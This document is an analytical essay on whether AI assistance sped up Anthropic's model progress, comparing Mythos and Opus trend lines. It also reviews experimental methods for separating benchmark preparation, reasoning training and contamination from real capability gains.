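Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 came from Anthropic at almost the same time, so whatever lifted Mythos Preview above the trend line didn't lift everything the company was making. If AI assistance had sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. thezvi takes the comparison as evidence that Mythos Preview's extra size put it above the trend. But a new research method that Anthropic used only for Mythos Preview would produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or method was the cause.

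Opus 4.7 also has weaknesses as a test of AI assistance. The release dates don't show when Anthropic trained each model, and Opus 4.7 may have been an update of an older base model that couldn't benefit from the latest research. We also don't know whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on material that Mythos Preview had produced. If it did, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the old line without that material, so its position on the line wouldn't rule out a contribution from Mythos Preview.

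In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend line. In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above that line as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took as a sign that progress wasn't accelerating further.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, was the first Opus model above the old line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a score of 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from the 161.3 of Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". If Opus 5 was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been, the Opus series gained roughly 8.5 points in the 99 days after Opus 4.7, or about 31 points a year. A chart of Opus models alone would therefore have shown no bend in April and a sharp one in July. The gain may have spread from the Mythos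 models to the Opus models, or Opus 5 may have been larger than its predecessors. Either way, the date of a bend depends on which of a company's models are plotted.

By September, Anthropic had reached the firmer conclusion that the jump at Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that moved the whole trend line upward (a level shift) without permanently speeding up progress (a slope change). The two-piece fit in April couldn't have distinguished between these, because only one model came after the jump.

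The scores published since then support this interpretation:

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI in September's fit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The best score rose by 2.5 points in 84 days, or about 11 points a year. At the old slope of 13.6 points a year, it would have risen by 3.1 points. At the two slopes estimated in April, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, it would have risen by 6.6 and 15.5 points. The wide intervals leave some room for the lower April estimate, but very little for the higher one.

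A level shift is also some evidence against a lasting, AI-driven acceleration, though not against AI having helped with a single research advance. If AI had begun to speed up all of Anthropic's research, we would expect the faster pace to continue, especially as the models got better. A move to a larger model or a single research advance would more naturally produce one jump.

### Can a steady trend rule out AI-driven progress?

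Anthropic's later assessments rely more heavily on the rule-out argument, in which a steady trend is evidence that AI isn't accelerating progress. For the argument to work, everything else that affects the pace must stay the same or improve. If $o$ is the pace that the other inputs would sustain on their own, as a fraction of the old pace, and $m$ is the factor by which AI multiplies it, then

$$\text{measured slope ratio} = o \times m$$

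Suppose the other inputs slow down by 30% while AI makes progress 1.4 times as fast. The ratio is $0.7 \times 1.4 = 0.98$, so the trend looks steady. Someone applying the rule-out argument would conclude that AI hadn't accelerated anything, even though progress would be 30% slower without it.

The other inputs could well slow down, because chips, researchers and new data may become harder to get and discoveries harder to make. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assumes that returns to research effort diminish over time. In its September card, it describes the use of recent AI models inside the company as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is true, the trend stayed steady partly because of AI, and progress would have slowed without it.

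Whether this matters for the policy depends on what "acceleration" means. If it means progress faster than in the past, a steady trend shows there has been none. But Anthropic says it cares about the model's contribution to the pace of AI development, which is the difference between the actual pace and what the pace would have been without the model. A steady trend doesn't measure that difference.

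The argument works better for the threshold Anthropic actually uses, which is a doubling of the pace. For AI to do that without any visible acceleration, the pace sustained by the other inputs would have to fall by half. A drop that large is less likely than one of 30%, and Anthropic would probably notice it in its own budgets and staffing. Measurement error weakens the argument somewhat, because if a 30% acceleration can go undetected in the AECI, AI could be doubling the pace while the other inputs slow by only 35%.

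An index that averages over many subjects can also stay on trend while a few research skills accelerate, and those skills matter most for this threshold because they could start the feedback loop. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to METR's statement in Anthropic's September card, the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, a result consistent with an above-trend increase in some capabilities relevant to AI research. However, METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the model for similar tasks, and it found the model still below expert level at work requiring more judgement.

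## What kind of evidence can identify the cause?

METR suspected that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.1 for tasks like those in METR's test, and the same suspicion could apply to any benchmark history. Newer models may score higher because developers have prepared them for the kinds of question found in benchmarks. Showing whether this is the reason takes an experiment, not just scores and dates. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran such an experiment on 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

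They call this preparation "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, because the developer doesn't have to use any questions from the test. For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

### Giving every model the same preparation

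All 56 were base models, without any later tuning, and they ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Below the threshold $c_e$ a model does no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an earlier one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute.

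That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. But $\theta$, like a year term, includes the effect of everything that changed around then, such as better designs, cleaner data and more training on the test task.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. They also fine-tuned only older models and compared them with unmodified copies, to see whether task training alone could create a lead of the same size.

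| Comparison (percentage points) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal fine-tuning | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Fine-tuned older models' lead over untouched copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same lead after fine-tuning both groups | less than 1 | less than 1 |

### Why changing the models tells us more than dating them

A model's date can affect its accuracy in many ways, and $\theta$ combines all of these effects. Equal fine-tuning removes one of them. Once every model has had as much task training as it can use, earlier differences in task training no longer matter, so any remaining lead must come from something else. Similarly, the gardener could give two beds that grew at different rates as much feed as the plants can use, then check whether the difference remains.

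Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used scores from before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of the newer models' lead came from task training. They estimated that it accounted for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, while everything else accounted for −0.4 and 0.0 points, respectively. The GSM8K estimate of 0.0 has a standard error of 3.2 points, so other improvements could still have been worth about 6 points on that benchmark, a third of the original lead.

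The experiment shows that task training can close the gap, but not that task training caused it. Newer models might have been better at GSM8K because they had read more mathematics, and 600,000 worked problems could have made up for that too. The evidence is stronger for MMLU, because another experiment separated knowledge from the format of the test. A tester can list the options and have the model pick a letter, or check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the second format, the newer models had no significant lead on MMLU even without fine-tuning. On ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use the second format, the newer models had no lead until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave them leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points. So the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice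 questions, but probably didn't know more than older ones with equal compute.

The causal reading also assumes that there is enough fine-tuning for earlier exposure to make no further difference, and that fine-tuning at the end works much like mixing the same examples into pretraining. Results on harder benchmarks cast some doubt on the first assumption. Fine-tuning reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning examples suited these tests less well. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the same explanation could be given for any remaining lead.

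All the fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, which would cost roughly $20,000 at $2 an hour. Repeating the experiment on frontier models would require their weights, which the leading companies keep private, so money is not the main obstacle.

### What later studies found

These results are dated, because the newest of the 56 models is from June 2024 and none is a reasoning model. Later studies use newer models but compare them differently.

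Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models, none above 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between benchmarks, which is 1 for identical rankings of the models and 0 for unrelated ones, from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Much of the apparent difference in ability between these models was therefore due to unequal preparation. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. This gives some support for giving each model one number, as the ECI does, but only when the models are equally prepared.

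The question matters most for reasoning models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model in the same way, using reinforcement learning first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Afterwards, the average lead had almost vanished.

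Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But they prepared the base models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is a version of the training under study. The result could equally mean that reasoning training works and that a small amount is enough. The 27-point figure comes from scores in other papers, so differences in testing may account for some of it. One group of models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much stronger R1, kept its lead throughout. They infer that learning from a strong model can add ability that brief preparation doesn't.

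They also found a weakness in using ordinary fine-tuning to equalize models, which is that the choice of examples can influence the result. When they fine-tuned one base model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

A dated fit that uses benchmark scores to measure capability will still count training on the test task as algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "software progress". A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its estimate was probably too high for this reason, since later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks.

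### One base model, with and without reasoning training

A researcher can measure what reasoning training adds by training a copy of a base model and testing it against the original. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The difference must come from the reinforcement learning, because the two models share their pretraining.

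Because Zhang, Lu and colleagues had both models, they could also test where the gain came from. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. Next, they let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token (a word or part of one) wherever the two models' preferences differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from the few positions where the models preferred different tokens. The effects may overlap, so these percentages can't be treated as separate shares of the gain. The trained model's answers were also twice as long, so it is unclear how much of the gain it could have made at the old length.

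The design assumes that the base model hasn't already had the treatment. Outsiders can't check this for Qwen, because Alibaba hasn't published its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) offers a better starting point. The team released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They also removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning data and the earlier training data. They warn that when earlier data contains the test, even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as real ones. But they deliberately included written-out reasoning in the later part of base training, so comparing the base model with a reasoning version would miss whatever that material had already contributed.

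Even a perfect comparison gives the effect for only one base model on one set of tests. A stronger base model might gain more or less from the same training. Outsiders can't make the comparison for frontier models, because companies seldom release the base model behind a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues note that even Qwen 3 32B, whose weights are public, has no released base model.

Epoch AI tried the nearest substitute in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics tests. This estimate measures the effect of reasoning training only if o1 is GPT-4o plus that training and little else, which only OpenAI could confirm.

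### Leaving out one ingredient

The ablations on the origin of algorithmic progress changed one part of a network at a time, but the same method works for data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select documents that resemble benchmark examples. The paper compares selection methods using the same amount of text, so a difference in scores reflects which documents the model was trained on rather than how much text it was given.

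Ablation results apply to the real model only if an ingredient has about the same effect there as in the experiment. Often it doesn't, because ingredients interact. Testing ten ingredients one at a time takes eleven training runs, but testing every combination takes 1,024.

Those runs are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which took 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, cost $2.75 million. Reinforcement learning and the other late stages took about nine of those days, so repeating them would cost around $440,000. Changing something in pretraining would mean paying for nearly the whole run again. The model used about $10^{24}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per training token. That is a thousandth of the $10^{27}$ that would be on trend for a frontier model in 2026. Only a frontier company could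 afford to repeat a run of the larger size, and it would normally rather spend the money on its next model. Outsiders also lack the training recipe, so they wouldn't know what to leave out.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Researchers therefore run most ablations on small models, but some effects may appear only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that the most important advances depend on compute, as the transformer's advantage does. If so, small experiments would miss the changes most likely to have caused a jump in capability.

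An effect can also change direction. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models trained with a known number of copies of a mathematics test in their data. With few copies, training for longer improved the models' predictions on the test, and with many copies it made them worse. The turning point was 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters, but only one copy for models with 93 million. So at ten copies, longer training improves the smaller model's predictions but worsens those of a model less than three times its size.

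The best reply is to repeat the ablation at several model sizes and see whether the effect changes. Layer normalization, for example, sped up training in the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. An effect that stable is fairly safe to extrapolate. If the effect grows or shrinks with size, researchers at least know to be careful about extrapolating it. Developers also rely on small experiments. Ettinger and colleagues used them to make many decisions about Olmo 3, although they needed substitute measures for some tasks because small models scored no better than chance.

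Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found another partial remedy: fine-tuning models on task examples before testing them. Without fine-tuning, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold was $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, about 23 times lower. Some abilities that seem to require a large model can therefore be measured in a small one after fine-tuning. This doesn't help with methods that actually need scale, and a thousandfold extrapolation remains risky even when the effect looks stable.

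### Companies that changed at different times

When companies adopt a method at different dates, those that haven't adopted it yet can show what would have happened to the early adopters without it. This uses the same logic as the WeirdML comparison, but with companies instead of benchmarks.

The study of test-task training contains a near example. Before November 2023, several developers of Chinese-English models, including those behind Baichuan and InternLM, had trained models that did unusually well for their compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues sorted the 56 models by language instead of date, the bilingual models led by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed this lead as well. This would be expected if some developers had started task training earlier than others and the date was only a rough marker for it. But the two groupings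 overlap considerably, so this is not an independent test.

Reasoning training spread in a similar way, from OpenAI in September 2024 to Anthropic in February 2025. A researcher could check whether each company's scores rose above their own trend when it adopted the training. The comparison assumes that the companies' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel and that the early adopters didn't affect the others. The second assumption is doubtful, since DeepSeek published its method and companies can train on one another's output.

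This design takes very little work because the scores already exist, but there are very few companies. DeepSeek and Google started in the same month, so there are only 12 ways to assign the four companies' dates. Even if the true dates fit the scores best, that would happen by chance one time in 12. Using companies that changed early as a comparison for those that changed later also biases the estimate when the effect grows over time, as Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). OpenAI was still improving its reasoning models in February 2025, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would underestimate the method's benefit.

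### What companies would have to publish

All of these designs would be easier if companies disclosed how they made their models. *AI software progress* reports that Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores about 12 points higher on the ECI, so if the estimate is right, more training compute can't explain the gain. Cases where compute falls and scores rise help to separate the effect of compute from that of methods, but this one depends on an outside estimate of a figure that OpenAI could disclose.

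Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appears in their training data. Outsiders can't calculate these figures without the data, just as they can't check Anthropic's interviews about Mythos Preview.

Publishing such figures costs little compared with a training run. The main drawback is that competitors can use them, which is why the most complete disclosure comes from a non-profit institute whose models are not at the frontier. A company could still report its base models' scores, its compute for each stage and the date it began using a method, without releasing any weights. Researchers would have to assume that the figures were accurate and that companies counted the same things. Even exact figures can't separate the effects of causes that always changed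 together. In *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments as the best source of better evidence.

### How curves can help

Experiments are too expensive to run on every change a developer makes, but a curve can help in choosing which changes to test. The 90% range for the ECI's bend, from March 2023 to August 2024, points to practices that developers adopted before or during those months. The date doesn't have to be exact. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved their dividing line from November 2023 to September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models still led by 6 to 7 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K.

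A fitted line also forecasts what would have happened without a change, and comparing companies requires that forecast. Anthropic's line through its earlier models provided one in April 2026. Only Mythos Preview was well above the line, so the obvious first step was to compare its training records with those of Opus 4.7.

The size of a gap also helps test a proposed cause, because the cause has to be large enough to fill it. Newer models led older ones by 19.1 points on GSM8K, and task training raised the older models' scores by 22.3, enough to account for the lead. If it had added only 5 points, most of the lead would have needed another explanation. For the 2024 bend, the gap is about 12 ECI points by the end of 2025. If an experiment found that reasoning training added 4 points, two thirds of that gap would remain unexplained. A finding of 20 points would still be consistent with the curve,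 because other sources of progress may have been slowing down at the same time.
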